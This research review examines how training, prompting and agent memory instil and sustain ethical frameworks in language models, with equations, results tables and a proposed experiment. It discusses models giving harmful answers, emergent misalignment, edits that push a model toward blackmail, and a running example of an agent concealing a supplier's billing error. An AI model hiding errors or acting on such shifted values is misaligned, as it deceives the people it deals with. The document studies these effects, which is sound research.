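| Virtuous | Harassment | 22.0 | 47 | 65 | 95 | 47 |
| Virtuous | Illegal acts | 9.5 | 69 | 60 | 91 | 53 |
| Subordinate | Broad | 15.8 | 25 | 30 | 42 | 33 |
| Subordinate | Harassment | 35.8 | 60 | 79 | 89 | 68 |
| Subordinate | Illegal acts | 19.4 | 72 | 73 | 94 | 63 |

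Even narrow training made every model much safer, including on types of harm that its training data didn't cover. The deontological model trained on illegal requests gave harmful answers to 15.2% of misinformation requests, compared with 90.7% for the helpful-only model. Del Pinal and colleagues call this "emergent alignment". It is the counterpart of emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general.

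The constitutions' safety ranking changed with the training set. After broad training, the virtuous model was the safest, and the consequentialist and deontological models were statistically tied. After training on harassment alone, the consequentialist model was the safest. On misinformation, the three models were about equally safe after broad training, giving harmful answers 3.0% to 5.2% of the time. After training on illegal acts alone, those rates were 24.4% for the consequentialist model, 15.2% for the deontological model and 13.3% for the virtuous one. The researchers conclude that anyone choosing a constitution should test how well it carries over to unfamiliar cases.

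The evidence for these changes in rank is much weaker than the evidence that all the models improved. After harassment training, the consequentialist and virtuous models are only 3.5 points apart. The significance test treats five answers to the same request as five independent observations. Each condition also has only one trained model, so a second training run could easily produce a different order.

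The subordinate model was the least safe under all three training sets. Its constitution requires it to accept the user as the proper source of practical judgement, and in HarmBench the user makes the harmful requests.

### A framework or general goodness

The models' moral beliefs moved in different directions after broad training. The consequentialist model's agreement with deontology fell from 63% to 13%, while the deontological model's agreement with utilitarianism fell from 61% to 16%. If the training had only taught the models to be good assistants, their beliefs should all have moved in roughly the same direction.

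To measure how specific each change was, the researchers compared a model's shift towards its own framework with its average shift towards the other three outlooks:

$$V_i = \Delta_i^{\text{self}} - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j \neq \text{self}} \Delta_{ij}$$

Each $\Delta$ is the change in agreement from the helpful-only model, in percentage points. The broad consequentialist model moved 21 points towards utilitarianism and an average of 28.1 points away from the other outlooks, so its $V$ is 49.1. The broad deontological model's $V$ is 20.4. Across the two narrow sets, $V$ averaged 33.9 for the consequentialist models and 37.5 for the deontological ones.

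Oddly, broad deontological training left the model's agreement with deontology unchanged at 63%, and its score came entirely from moving away from other views. Narrow training raised agreement to 96% and 94%. The broad model rejected deontological statements less often than the helpful-only model (12% versus 26%), but it hedged more.

For the virtuous model, $V$ was −0.4 after broad training and averaged 3.4 after narrow training. The helpful-only model already sided with virtue ethics on 93% of the relevant statements, so this test could hardly detect an effect. The broad subordinate model hedged so much that its agreement with all four outlooks fell, although it openly rejected only 5% of the statements about deference.

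These results are fairly good evidence that the consequentialist and deontological models learned something specific to their frameworks. But the revised answers were full of phrases such as "inviolable dignity", and the test statements use much of the same vocabulary, so the models may partly have learned a way of talking. Claude's judging was also inconsistent. In one published example, the consequentialist model answered "Yes" to a statement about developing virtues and justified it by the good results, which Claude counted as disagreement with virtue ethics. Claude counted the deontological model's "Yes" as agreement, even though that model tied its answer to the priority of duty.

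Neither test included a case like the unaudited billing error, where the frameworks imply different actions. The experiment therefore shows that justifications in training data can change which moral statements a model endorses, but it doesn't show whether they would change how an agent handles an invoice.

### Rewards computed from a framework

An and Du (2026) trained models on choices where ethical frameworks disagree in *MoralReason*. They used 680 two-action scenarios from the existing MoralChoice dataset, all of which had divided human annotators. Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned through each scenario as a utilitarian, a deontologist and a virtue ethicist, and the action it chose each time became the label for that framework. In one scenario, a soldier finds a wounded enemy who will soon be able to fight again. The utilitarian label was to kill him, and the labels for the other two frameworks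 were to refuse.

The three labels differed in 171 scenarios, about a quarter of the total. An and Du used 119 of these for training and 50 for testing. For each framework, they used an algorithm called GRPO to train a separate copy of Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba. The model writes four answers to each scenario, a formula scores them, and GRPO makes the answers that score above their average more likely.

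The score has two parts. The first rewards the choice of action:

$$R_{\text{align}} = \begin{cases} +3 & \text{if the action matches the framework's label} \\ -1 & \text{if it does not} \\ -3 & \text{if the decision is unclear} \end{cases}$$

The second rewards the use of words from a list $W_f$ associated with framework $f$:

$$R_{\text{keyword}} = \min(0.3 \times \text{number of words from } W_f \text{ in the reasoning},\; 2)$$

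The total reward is the sum of the decision and keyword rewards. An and Du capped the keyword reward so that a model could not make up for a wrong decision with the right vocabulary. The cap achieves this, because a wrong answer with every keyword scores 1 and a right answer with none scores 3. But GRPO compares answers within a group. When all four answers choose the same action, their scores differ only by keywords, so the training rewards vocabulary alone.

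The test prompt did not mention any framework. The researchers measured the result with an alignment score. If $s^f$ is the rate at which a model's choices match the labels for framework $f$, the score is

$$\tilde{s}^f = \frac{\exp(s^f/\tau)}{\sum_{f'} \exp(s^{f'}/\tau)}$$

where $\tau$ is a constant that controls how strongly the formula magnifies differences. The three scores for a model always add up to 1.

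| Model | Utilitarian score | Deontological score | Virtue score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.207 | 0.207 | 0.586 |
| Trained on utilitarian rewards | 0.964 | 0.014 | 0.022 |
| Trained on deontological rewards | 0.265 | 0.657 | 0.079 |

The virtue-trained model never beat its starting score.

If $\tau$ were 0.1, for example, a score of 0.964 would mean that the model's choices matched the utilitarian labels about 42 percentage points more often than the deontological ones. The score isn't the percentage of scenarios in which the model made the utilitarian choice. With the same $\tau$, the deontological model's choices would match the deontological labels only 9 points more often than the utilitarian ones, a difference of four to five of the 50 test scenarios. An and Du also report the best score that each model reached on the test scenarios during training, which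 makes the figures somewhat optimistic. The test scenarios come from the same dataset as the training ones, although An and Du call the test "out-of-distribution".

The utilitarian result is large enough to hold despite these reservations, but the deontological result is less secure. When deontology and utilitarianism conflict in the labels, virtue ethics usually agrees with deontology. A model that had learned deontology should therefore have scored second-highest on virtue ethics, but the model trained on deontology scored second-highest on utilitarianism.

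An and Du attribute the failure of virtue training to the base model's existing bias towards virtue ethics. The constitution experiment gives this some support, since its helpful-only Mistral model also favoured virtue ethics from the start. But a score of 0.586 left plenty of room for improvement, as the utilitarian model shows, and an existing bias doesn't explain why the virtue score fell during training.

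The bias may come partly from the labels. With two actions and three frameworks, every disagreement is two against one. The label counts and correlations that An and Du report imply that virtue ethics disagreed with the other two frameworks in only about 17 of the 171 disagreements, compared with about 55 for deontology and 99 for utilitarianism. A model that doesn't favour virtue ethics could therefore score well on it by choosing the action that most moral views support. To find out whether virtue ethics can be trained in, researchers would need many more cases in which it disagrees with both other frameworks.

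### Training on games

Games make it easy to turn a framework into a reward, because their outcomes are already numbers. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets more points by defecting, whatever the other does, but both get more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. A utilitarian reward can be the sum of the two players' points. A deontological reward can instead penalise a forbidden act, such as defecting against a partner who has just cooperated.

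In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2024), an early study of this approach, Tennant and colleagues trained language models on a repeated version of the game with separate utilitarian and deontological rewards. According to An and Du, the trained models carried their frameworks over to similar games, but the long training and the games' similarity make it hard to tell how general the learning was.

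Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, used supervised training instead. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first and the other sees that move before responding. A self-interested agent, which they call *homo economicus*, maximises its own expected payoff:

$$u_{\text{econ}} = \sum_\zeta \eta(x, \hat{y}, \zeta)\,\pi(\zeta)$$

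Here $x$ is the agent's strategy, $\hat{y}$ is its beliefs about the opponent, $\zeta$ is a complete sequence of moves, $\eta$ is the probability of that sequence and $\pi$ is the agent's payoff from it. A Kantian-style agent, *homo moralis*, also considers what it would earn if its opponent followed the same strategy:

$$u_{\text{kant}} = (1-\kappa)\sum_\zeta \eta(x, \hat{y}, \zeta)\,\pi(\zeta) + \kappa\sum_\zeta \eta(x, x, \zeta)\,\pi(\zeta)$$

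The researchers set $\kappa$, the weight on this moral term, to 0.5. In one of their training examples, each player gets 81 if both cooperate and 38 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 90 and the cooperator gets 34. If the first player cooperates, a self-interested second player defects, because 90 is more than 81. The Kantian-style agent also considers that if everyone did this, each player would average 62, halfway between 90 and 34, compared with 81 if everyone cooperated. Under the researchers' assumptions about opponents, cooperating first and reciprocating cooperation scores 65.3 for this agent, while cooperating first but exploiting cooperators scores 56.6.

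This differs from deontology, since a deontologist who thinks it wrong to exploit someone's trust would not start doing so because the payoffs had changed. The trained Kantian-style agent repaid cooperation in only 32% of runs when a lone defector got 90, an exploited cooperator 10 and mutual cooperators 45 each. With those payoffs, universal exploitation averages 50 per player, which beats universal cooperation.

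Lu and colleagues trained each agent on 400 examples. To compare training with prompting, they also gave GPT-4o, without this training, a prompt describing it either as purely self-interested or as balancing self-interest with Kantian principles. They tested all the agents on the training game and two others. In the trust game, one player can invest money with another, who then decides whether to return some of it. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and both get very little if the other rejects the offer. The figures are percentages of runs.

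| Agent | Repays cooperation (prisoner's dilemma) | Returns money (trust game) | Accepts an unequal split (ultimatum game) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no framework | 98 | 95 | 92 |
| Prompted, self-interested | 100 | 97 | 95 |
| Prompted, Kantian-style | 99 | 99 | 52 |
| Trained, self-interested | 0 | 55 | 56 |
| Trained, Kantian-style | 89 | 88 | 49 |

In the game used for training, the trained agents differed by 89 points and the prompted agents by one. In the trust game, training again produced a much larger difference between the two agents than prompting did.

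The ultimatum game reversed this pattern, with prompts producing a gap of 43 points and training a gap of only 7. The trained self-interested agent also irrationally rejected every offer of 15 points when rejection would leave it with 10. The prompted self-interested agent accepted the same offer in 74% of runs. Training on the prisoner's dilemma had therefore not simply taught the agent to maximise its own payoff.

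The comparison may also put prompting at a disadvantage, because the researchers tried only one simple prompt for each outlook and limited answers to 20 characters, too few to work through the payoffs. OpenAI's reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini almost never cooperated in the first two games, even without a prompt telling them to be selfish.

### Beyond the games

Lu and colleagues also asked the trained agents about self-driving cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save a larger number of pedestrians. On a scale from 0 to 100, the self-interested agent's willingness to buy such a car averaged 87.5 when the scenario had it travelling with a co-worker, but only 20 when the companion was a relative. The Kantian-style agent gave about 66 in both cases. Ordinary GPT-4o gave similar answers to the Kantian-style agent, 71 with a co-worker and 66 with a relative, so the evidence that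 training on games changed answers on this quite different subject comes mainly from the self-interested agent.

A pricing experiment in which two agents played competing firms for 300 rounds comes closer to the long-run question. In each round, the agents received recent market data and their own written plans and insights, then set prices. Lu and colleagues calculated that the price would be 1.47 under full competition and 1.93 under a monopoly. When the prompt emphasised long-run profit, pairs of self-interested agents averaged 1.73 over the last 20 rounds, and pairs of Kantian-style agents averaged 1.64. When the prompt encouraged price cuts, the averages were 1.48 and 1.44.

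The trained agents therefore still differed after hundreds of rounds of rereading their own notes. Each condition had only three runs, though, and final prices alone can't show whether the gap had grown or shrunk. When a self-interested agent competed with a Kantian-style one under the long-run-profit prompt, their average prices came within 0.03 of each other, with the Kantian-style agent's slightly higher, so an opponent can evidently narrow a difference that training produced.

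### Frameworks inside the model

Researchers can also look for ethical frameworks in a model's internal activity, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. One method is to train a probe, a simple formula for predicting a property of the text from these numbers.

*Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* describes probes that estimate how much each step of a model's reasoning draws on each of five ethical frameworks. The best probe for Meta's Llama-3.3-70B used layer 63 of 81, and the best one for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B used layer 17. Their errors were 22% and 17% lower than those of a baseline that used only the step's position in the reasoning. Many other layers worked almost as well, so neither model stores the framework in a single place.

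The improvement is modest, and it's unclear what the probes detected. Another language model labelled each step by reading its text, and the probes used the activity at the end of that same text, so they may have detected words such as "duty" rather than a principle that influences the decision.

Steering is a more direct test, because it changes the internal activity while the model writes. The researchers added a fixed direction $v$ to the activity $h$ of one layer, with strength $\alpha$:

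$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

They derived $v$ by comparing reasoning that kept to one framework with reasoning that switched between several. Before steering, both models were slightly more accurate on moral benchmarks when they kept to one framework. Steering increased this advantage from 2.8 to 4.0 points in Qwen, but in Llama a 1.3-point advantage became a 0.2-point deficit. Only the steered models ran in a compressed form, which could account for such small changes. They did not test whether steering could turn a utilitarian model into a deontological one, so the results provide little evidence about whether it could replace framework training.

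Model editing alters selected weights to change a model's response to a particular input. Researchers developed it to correct facts. Huang, Tan and colleagues, in *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*, applied it to moral conduct, with a benchmark of 1,001 scenarios. An edit might change a security guard's response to shoplifting from calling the police to blackmailing the thief. Ideally, an edited model $f^*$ should give the same answers as the original model $f$ to every input outside the set of edits, $X_E$:

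$$f^*(x) = f(x) \quad \text{for all } x \notin X_E$$

The researchers found that edits could also shift a model's moral judgements across many other scenarios, towards either good or harmful behaviour. This agrees with the constitution experiment, in which training on harassment alone changed answers about weapons and beliefs about duty. One explanation, the persona selection model, is that a language model learns to simulate many characters from its original training text, and later training mostly selects and refines one of them. A few examples of one kind of conduct could then select a whole character. This explanation fits the results, but neither study looked inside the models to check whether a character had been selected.

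### Trained and prompted frameworks compared

It is unknown whether training on a full ethical framework produces a larger initial divergence than prompting with the same text. Among these studies, only the game experiments of Lu and colleagues compare training and prompting directly, and they concern self-interest and a Kantian-style calculation, not the major ethical theories. Del Pinal and colleagues did not test the helpful-only model with a constitution in its prompt, and An and Du did not give their base model a utilitarian or deontological prompt. None of these studies trained a model on care ethics.

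Neither training nor prompting clearly applies a framework to a wider range of situations. Trained frameworks carried over to requests, scenarios and games that were absent from training, but unevenly. For example, the self-interested agent refused a profitable offer. A prompt can name a principle that applies to any task, if the model understands the principle and acts on it. But restricting a model to one framework by prompt can lower its agreement with benchmarks' moral labels. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, models that reasoned in set steps agreed with the labels 60.8% of the time when they could mix frameworks, and 53.4% when the prompt restricted them to one.

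Training has a clearer advantage in durability, at least in principle, because a trained framework doesn't depend on the context window, where summarising and crowding can weaken a prompt. But a trained framework can still change. In *MoralReason*, the deontological model's score peaked at step 75 of 150 and then declined, even though the reward stayed the same. Later training on other data, including the agent's own output, could change the framework further. When the hospital replaces its model with a newer one, it can copy a framework prompt across in seconds but has to repeat the fine-tuning.

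Testing whether a trained framework also leaves lasting traces in memory and skills would require a control other than deleting the prompt. Researchers could give the trained agent's memories and skills to a copy of the original model. If that copy behaved differently from one without them, the memories and skills would have to be the cause.

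## A simple model of amplification and wash-out, and the experiment that would test it

A few lines of arithmetic show what it takes for the difference between two agents to shrink, persist or grow. Let $x_t$ be the probability that an agent reports a billing error no supplier will ever notice, after $t$ steps of work. A step might be one invoice or one rewrite of the agent's memory. Suppose the hospital's deontological agent starts at 0.90 and its utilitarian agent at 0.50. These values are invented, as are the rates below. The gap and the amplification ratio are

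$$G_t = x_t^{D} - x_t^{U}, \qquad A_t = \frac{G_t}{G_0}$$

A ratio above 1 means amplification, and a ratio between 0 and 1 means partial wash-out. A negative ratio means the agents have swapped places. The ratio is unreliable when the initial gap is tiny. For example, a rise from 0.02 to 0.06 gives a ratio of 3 but may be noise.

### A pull towards the default

Suppose the model's default character would report the error with probability $m$, and each step moves the agent a fraction $k$ of the way there:

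$$x_{t+1} = (1-k)x_t + km$$

With $m = 0.80$ and $k = 0.1$, the first step takes the deontological agent from 0.90 to 0.89 and the utilitarian agent from 0.50 to 0.53. Subtracting one agent's equation from the other's cancels $m$ and leaves $G_t = (1-k)^t G_0$, so the default affects where the agents end up but not how fast they converge. After 20 steps the gap has fallen from 0.40 to about 0.05.

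If $k$ is 0.01, the gap is still 0.33 after 20 steps and takes about 207 steps to fall to 0.05. In a short experiment, this slow wash-out would look like persistence.

Now leave the framework prompt in place. It pulls the agent towards a target $f$ with strength $p$:

$$x_{t+1} = (1-k-p)x_t + km + pf$$

The gap then settles at

$$G_\infty = \frac{p}{k+p}\,(f_D - f_U)$$

With targets of 0.90 and 0.50 and both pulls at 0.1, the permanent gap is 0.20. If someone then deletes the prompt, $p$ becomes zero and the gap falls to about 0.02 over the next 20 steps.

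The same equation can also make the gap between two agents grow. If they start at 0.75 and 0.65 under these prompts, the first moves to 0.85 and the second stays at 0.65, so the gap doubles from 0.10 to 0.20. This happens because the prompts take time to have their full effect, and the equation has no self-reinforcing term. A growing gap alone is therefore not evidence that experience reinforces a framework.

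### Copying past choices

Memory can add a different effect. In a simple case, the harness retrieves one old record at random, the agent copies the choice in it, and the harness stores the new choice as another record. This is a Pólya urn, in which someone draws a ball at random and puts it back with another ball of the same colour. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) covers a large family of such models, with applications from biology to economics.

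Start the deontological agent with nine records of reporting and one of silence, and the utilitarian agent with five of each. If $n$ records contain a share $x$ of reports, the expected share after one more choice is

$$x\,\frac{nx+1}{n+1} + (1-x)\,\frac{nx}{n+1} = x$$

Averaged over many copies, the gap therefore stays at 0.40 indefinitely. Individual copies vary, because early choices change the share a lot and later ones barely change it. The first new record moves a utilitarian copy's share from 50% to either 45% or 55%, but at a thousand records, one more moves a 50% share by only 0.05 percentage points. In the long run, the standard deviation of the share is 0.15 among utilitarian copies and 0.09 among deontological ones. In about one in 68 pairs, the utilitarian copy ends up reporting more often than the deontological one.

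Reinforcement can also be stronger than proportional. If the chance of reporting is $x^2/(x^2+(1-x)^2)$, where $x$ is the share of reports in memory, a 60% share gives a 69% chance of reporting. Nearly every deontological copy then ends up always reporting, while half of the utilitarian copies end up always reporting and the other half never reporting. The average gap between the frameworks grows to about 0.50, but the bigger change is this split among copies that began with identical ethics. If the two frameworks had started at 0.70 and 0.30, most copies of the first would have ended up always reporting and most copies of the second never reporting, and the gap would have approached 1.

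Reinforcement that is weaker than proportional has the opposite effect. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (2025) describes a model of online recommendations in which weaker reinforcement evens out the clicks on two items, while reinforcement that is stronger than proportional eventually confines all clicks to one. For two agents that rely only on their records, evening out would mean wash-out at 50%, whatever the underlying model's default.

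The economist W. Brian Arthur studied a related process in markets. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), buyers arrive in random order and choose between technologies A and B, each of which becomes more useful as more people adopt it. One type of buyer prefers A, and values A at $a + r n_A$ and B at $b + r n_B$, where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of earlier adopters. If $a = 10$, $b = 8$ and $r = 0.1$, these buyers switch to B once it leads by more than 20 adopters. From then on everyone chooses B, and its lead can only grow. Arthur calls this outcome non-ergodic, meaning that small early events don't average out. He adds that the winner need not be the better technology and that small inducements may fail to dislodge it.

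An agent could become locked in like this without any change in its values. Once it has a tested routine for reporting errors, reporting takes less effort than working out an alternative. But unlike the buyers in Arthur's model, who keep what they chose, the agent can lose its routine if an engineer deletes it.

The evidence on which kind of reinforcement real agents show comes from tasks without moral content. *Experience Rot* (2026) gave agents experience of a kind of task and then made that experience out of date. Success on the final task was 46% with one earlier task in the conversation, 33% with three and 26% with ten. Agents whose experience was still valid succeeded 97–100% of the time. Under proportional reinforcement, ten times as many examples should multiply the odds of following the old habit by ten. The odds of failure rose only from about 1.2 to 2.8, which suggests that reinforcement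 is weaker than proportional, though failure is only an indirect measure of following the old habit.

According to *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025), a model that starts repeating a passage becomes more confident with each repetition, so the loop gets harder to leave. A log of fifty almost identical entries might have some of this effect, but varied entries probably would not.

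Cao, Xie and colleagues (2026) found a tendency to repeat choices in a larger study, *mini-psych-agent*. They ran three models through 25 psychological tasks with five memory arrangements, from no memory to a complete history. Memory made choices more predictable in the two models whose probabilities they could measure. In one planning task, GPT-5.6 Luna with its full history repeated its first choice of door 95.8% of the time, compared with 49.5% for simulated players trained on human data.

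### When each version learns only from the last

Some agents don't keep a growing pile of records. Their harness condenses the past into a short note, the next session works from that note, and the cycle repeats. The nearest theoretical result is about language. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, analysed a chain of learners in which each one sees data $d$ from the previous learner, infers a hypothesis $h$ about what produced it, and generates data for the next. The learners follow Bayes' rule:

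$$P(h \mid d) = \frac{P(d \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(d)}$$

$P(h)$ is the prior, the learner's bias before it sees any data. Each learner then picks a hypothesis at random in proportion to $P(h \mid d)$. If one generation's hypotheses are distributed according to the prior, so are the next generation's:

$$\sum_d P(h \mid d)\,P(d) = \sum_d P(d \mid h)\,P(h) = P(h)$$

A chain that can move between all the hypotheses approaches this distribution from any starting point. The first learner's data is one piece of evidence, while learners in every generation apply the prior again.

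Their example with two languages can be recast as a choice between two policies, reporting every billing error or reporting only those the supplier would find. Suppose half of the suppliers audit their accounts, agents depart from their policy 5% of the time, the prior favours reporting everything by 0.6 to 0.4, and each generation reads one record. These values match one of Griffiths and Kalish's own cases. The difference between chains that started with opposite policies then shrinks by 60% per generation, to about 1% of its original size after five generations. The calculation reduces exactly to the first equation above, with $m = 0.6$ and $k \approx 0.60$.

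How fast the difference shrinks depends on which cases enter the record. If 90% of suppliers audit, the difference shrinks by 92% in one generation, because both policies report audited errors and the record seldom shows which policy produced it. If no supplier audits, the difference shrinks by only 20%. An agent whose memory holds mostly routine cases should therefore lose its framework faster than one whose memory holds mostly hard cases.

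The proof assumes that all learners share one prior and see only their predecessor's data. A framework prompt that stays in place breaks the first assumption because it gives the two chains different priors, and each chain then converges to its own prior. An agent that keeps all its old records breaks the second assumption and behaves more like an urn model. The result also fails if agents never deviate from their policies and the policies never prescribe the same action, because every record then identifies its policy with certainty and the starting policy never changes.

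Engineers often set language models to favour the most probable output. If each learner in the example picks the most probable hypothesis instead of sampling, then about 95% of the time the chain ends up reporting everything, although the prior was only 60%. Any prior between 50% and 95% gives the same result. Repeated condensing could therefore exaggerate a mild default preference as well as restore it.

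Kalish (2007) confirmed the basic prediction in an experiment in which people passed on simple mathematical relationships. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) cautions that neural networks, which include language models, are not ideal Bayesian learners. But *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) points to similar dynamics in learners that don't use Bayes' rule, so the drift may not require ideal reasoning. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (2016) shows that the drift can be slowed. With training sessions of fixed length, what the first learner knew is soon lost, but a different schedule can keep most of the probability on the original set of hypotheses.

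### The experiment

The equations predict different results when someone removes the prompt, changes the memory or reruns the same agent. An experiment to distinguish between them would cross the starting framework with memory and skill distillation. It needs five prompts: utilitarian, deontological, care-based, virtue-based, and a neutral text of similar length. Agents would work in four set-ups under each prompt.

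| | No skill distillation | Skill distillation |
|---|---|---|
| **No memory** | Every task starts afresh | The harness turns records into skills, then deletes the records |
| **Memory** | Old records return in later tasks | Records and skills both return |

The experiment tests every combination of the factors because parts of an agent interact, and someone testing them one at a time could attribute an effect to the wrong part. With 20 runs of each of the 20 combinations, the experiment needs 400 runs.

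The prompts should not include instructions about the behaviour being tested. In *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity*, the utilitarian prompt instructs the agent to seek the greatest net benefit "even if this requires flexibility in rule enforcement", while the deontological prompt instructs it to comply strictly with established policies. Part of the 33-point gap in that study may come from telling one group that it could bend rules and the other that it could not.

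The distillation arm could borrow a control from *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026), which compares agents with no experience, agents with cleaned-up records and agents with a skill written from the same records. Here the records would have to come from the agent's own run, since a pool shared across frameworks would mix their ethics. Researchers should also check that agents use their skills. If the gap shrinks after distillation, the skill may have dropped the framework, or the agent may have ignored the skill. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026) found that agents rely on raw records but often overlook or misread condensed ones.

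At the start and after every 50 tasks, researchers would copy each agent and test the copy on 100 fixed cases in several wordings. Testing a copy keeps the test out of the working agent's memory. Some cases should be like the unaudited invoice, where the frameworks disagree, and others like the audited one. As a control, a fresh agent with the same prompt should take each test on the same day.

Twenty runs per combination is reasonable because results can vary widely between runs. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) tested several memory systems with three random seeds each (a seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a run). One system, which retrieves records by similarity, had success rates of 45%, 90% and 75% on the same set of tasks. The order of tasks also needs to vary, as in *AgentStream* (2026), which gives each seed the same tasks in a different order.

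The repeated runs allow a second measure alongside the amplification ratio. Let $B_t$ be the variance between the average results of the frameworks, and $W_t$ the average variance among runs that share a framework. The share of variation due to the framework is

$$S_t = \frac{B_t}{B_t + W_t}$$

The two urn examples, which started at 0.90 and 0.50, show why both measures are necessary.

| Copying of past choices | Final average gap | Amplification ratio | Share due to framework |
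|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 0.40 | 1.00 | 72% |
| Stronger than proportional | 0.50 | 1.25 | 33% |

In the second row, the frameworks have moved further apart, but knowing an agent's framework is now less useful for predicting what it will do. A researcher who reported only the ratio would call this amplification and miss that luck had become a larger influence than the framework.

### Removing the prompt and swapping memories

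Late in each run, the researchers would copy the agent's complete state and continue the run in two versions, one with the framework prompt and one without. If the gap disappears as soon as the prompt is removed, the prompt alone was sustaining it. A gradual decline over the next hundred tasks fits a pull towards the default. If the gap holds for hundreds of tasks, memory, skills or both are sustaining it, and comparing the four set-ups would show which.

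Swapping provides a further check. Researchers would give the utilitarian agent the deontological agent's memory, keep everything else the same, and measure how far its behaviour moves. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, supply a formula:

$$\text{shift} = \frac{b_{\text{swapped}} - b_{\text{own}}}{b_{\text{donor}} - b_{\text{own}}}$$

Here $b_{\text{own}}$ is the recipient's usual behaviour, $b_{\text{donor}}$ is the donor's, and $b_{\text{swapped}}$ is how the recipient behaves with the donor's history. If the deontological agent reports 90% of errors, the utilitarian agent reports 50%, and the utilitarian agent with the deontological agent's memory reports 74%, the result is 0.6, which means the memory moved the utilitarian agent 60% of the way towards the deontological agent's reporting rate.

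Choi and colleagues swapped models rather than values, having one model take over another's work in shopping, travel and search tasks. The second model tended to pick up the first model's habits, such as how often it mentioned checking its work. The effect was strongest when the second model received the raw history. It was much weaker when the researchers removed the first model's reasoning, and summaries tended to weaken it further. If ethical habits carry over in the same way, swapping raw records should change an agent's behaviour more than swapping distilled notes.

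### Whether anyone has run it

As of early December 2026, apparently no study has crossed ethical framework, memory and skill distillation. Six searches of arXiv, a repository of research preprints, for papers posted since June 2025 found none, but they did not cover the wider web and could have missed an unpublished or differently worded study. The MicroVerse project plans to test path dependence.

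The closest completed work is *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (Alisch, Murthy and colleagues, 2026), which concerns personas. The researchers ran a society of 50 agents ten times from identical starting conditions. Each agent had a fixed persona and wrote its own memory, and the researchers tested frozen copies at eleven checkpoints. In another run, they added an agent with a strongly authoritarian persona, then exchanged personas or memories between it and 20 ordinary agents.

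Giving an ordinary agent the authoritarian agent's memory moved its answers on personality tests about 60% of the way towards the authoritarian agent's. Swapping the persona instead had an only slightly smaller effect. The two effects need not add up to 100%, because they are distances across 105 measures.

Swapping also changed live behaviour. The authoritarian agent had fallen silent by the end of its run. An ordinary agent that kept its own persona but received the silent agent's memory and conversation history took no actions in the next 24 hours, compared with 49 in an unaltered continuation. However, silence is an easy habit to copy, and the effect can't be credited to memory alone because the agent also received the conversation history. All 20 exchanges used the same authoritarian donor. The study did not test distillation, and it measured personality and social activity, not moral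 choices.

In *Towards Human-Like Interaction*, Lan (2026) followed agents with different starting personalities through 48 simulated histories of 12 events each. Some agents could update their personality traits, and others learned only through memory. Individual differences survived in the agents whose traits could change. However, Lan's software limits how far experience can move a trait, so some of that persistence was built in.

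Studies of ethical frameworks have other gaps. The models that Ding and colleagues tested under ten moral framings accumulated no experience. *Echoes of Deeds* (2026) tests memory by presenting the same choice after a good, bad or neutral moral history, but it does not vary the framework. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) follows up on its 124 human participants after contact with a utilitarian or deontological model, but not on the models. The pricing experiment by Lu and colleagues combined different outlooks with a form of memory, but it had no comparison without notes.

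A smaller version of the experiment could show whether memory alone keeps two agents behaving differently after the prompts that made them differ are removed. It would test two frameworks, each with and without memory, and repeat each combination 20 times, for a total of 80 runs. Near the end, each run would split into two continuations, one with the prompt and one without it. This version would not test skill distillation.

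## How memory of past acts influences the next moral choice

If the hospital deletes its purchasing agent's deontological prompt after a month but keeps the agent's records, those records can carry the ethical framework forward as examples, even if nothing in the model's context mentions it. One record might describe how the agent found an under-billing of €43,200, reported it and paid in full. When another supplier bills for 90 boxes instead of 900, the harness searches the memory for similar cases, finds this record and adds it to the model's context alongside the new invoice. If the model follows the example and reports the error, the harness stores a second record of honest reporting, which it can retrieve in later cases.

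People don't always repeat their past conduct, however. *Echoes of Deeds* summarises research that found a good deed can encourage another (consistency) or seem to excuse a selfish act (licensing), and a bad deed can prompt someone to make amends (compensation). Language models may have learned all of these patterns from human writing. Consistency would tend to keep the deontological and utilitarian agents behaving differently. Licensing could make the deontological agent lapse after a run of honest reports, and compensation could make the utilitarian agent start reporting after repeatedly staying silent. Either effect would narrow the difference between the agents and might reverse it.

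The wording of the record could also affect the agent's next choice. "Saved €43,200 for dialysis patients" and "concealed a debt of €43,200" describe the same decision not to disclose a debt, but only the second gives the agent something to make up for.

### When the history stays and the prompt goes

The closest test of whether conversation history can replace a deleted prompt concerns a persona. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, studied an agent called Paul running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Because of a quirk in the harness, the model received Paul's persona only at the start of a session, though later calls still included the conversation history.

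Fraile Navarro reproduced this fault with different histories. After a rich exchange between Paul and a person, none of 20 sessions lost the persona in any obvious way. After a single automated check-in, all ten sessions failed in some way, and in eight the agent treated Paul as someone else. Fraile Navarro tried restoring the persona prompt in ten sessions, and it repaired all of them.

When a message didn't address Paul by name, all ten agents without the persona prompt replied normally, but when asked who they were, all ten identified themselves as Claude. Fraile Navarro added that question only in later tests, so the same failure may have gone unnoticed in some of the 20 sessions that seemed successful.

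These results come from one model and one persona, but they suggest that what a history contains matters more than whether the agent has one. Records in which the purchasing agent discusses what the hospital owes might sustain a deontological outlook, while a long list of entries such as "invoice matched, paid" might not.

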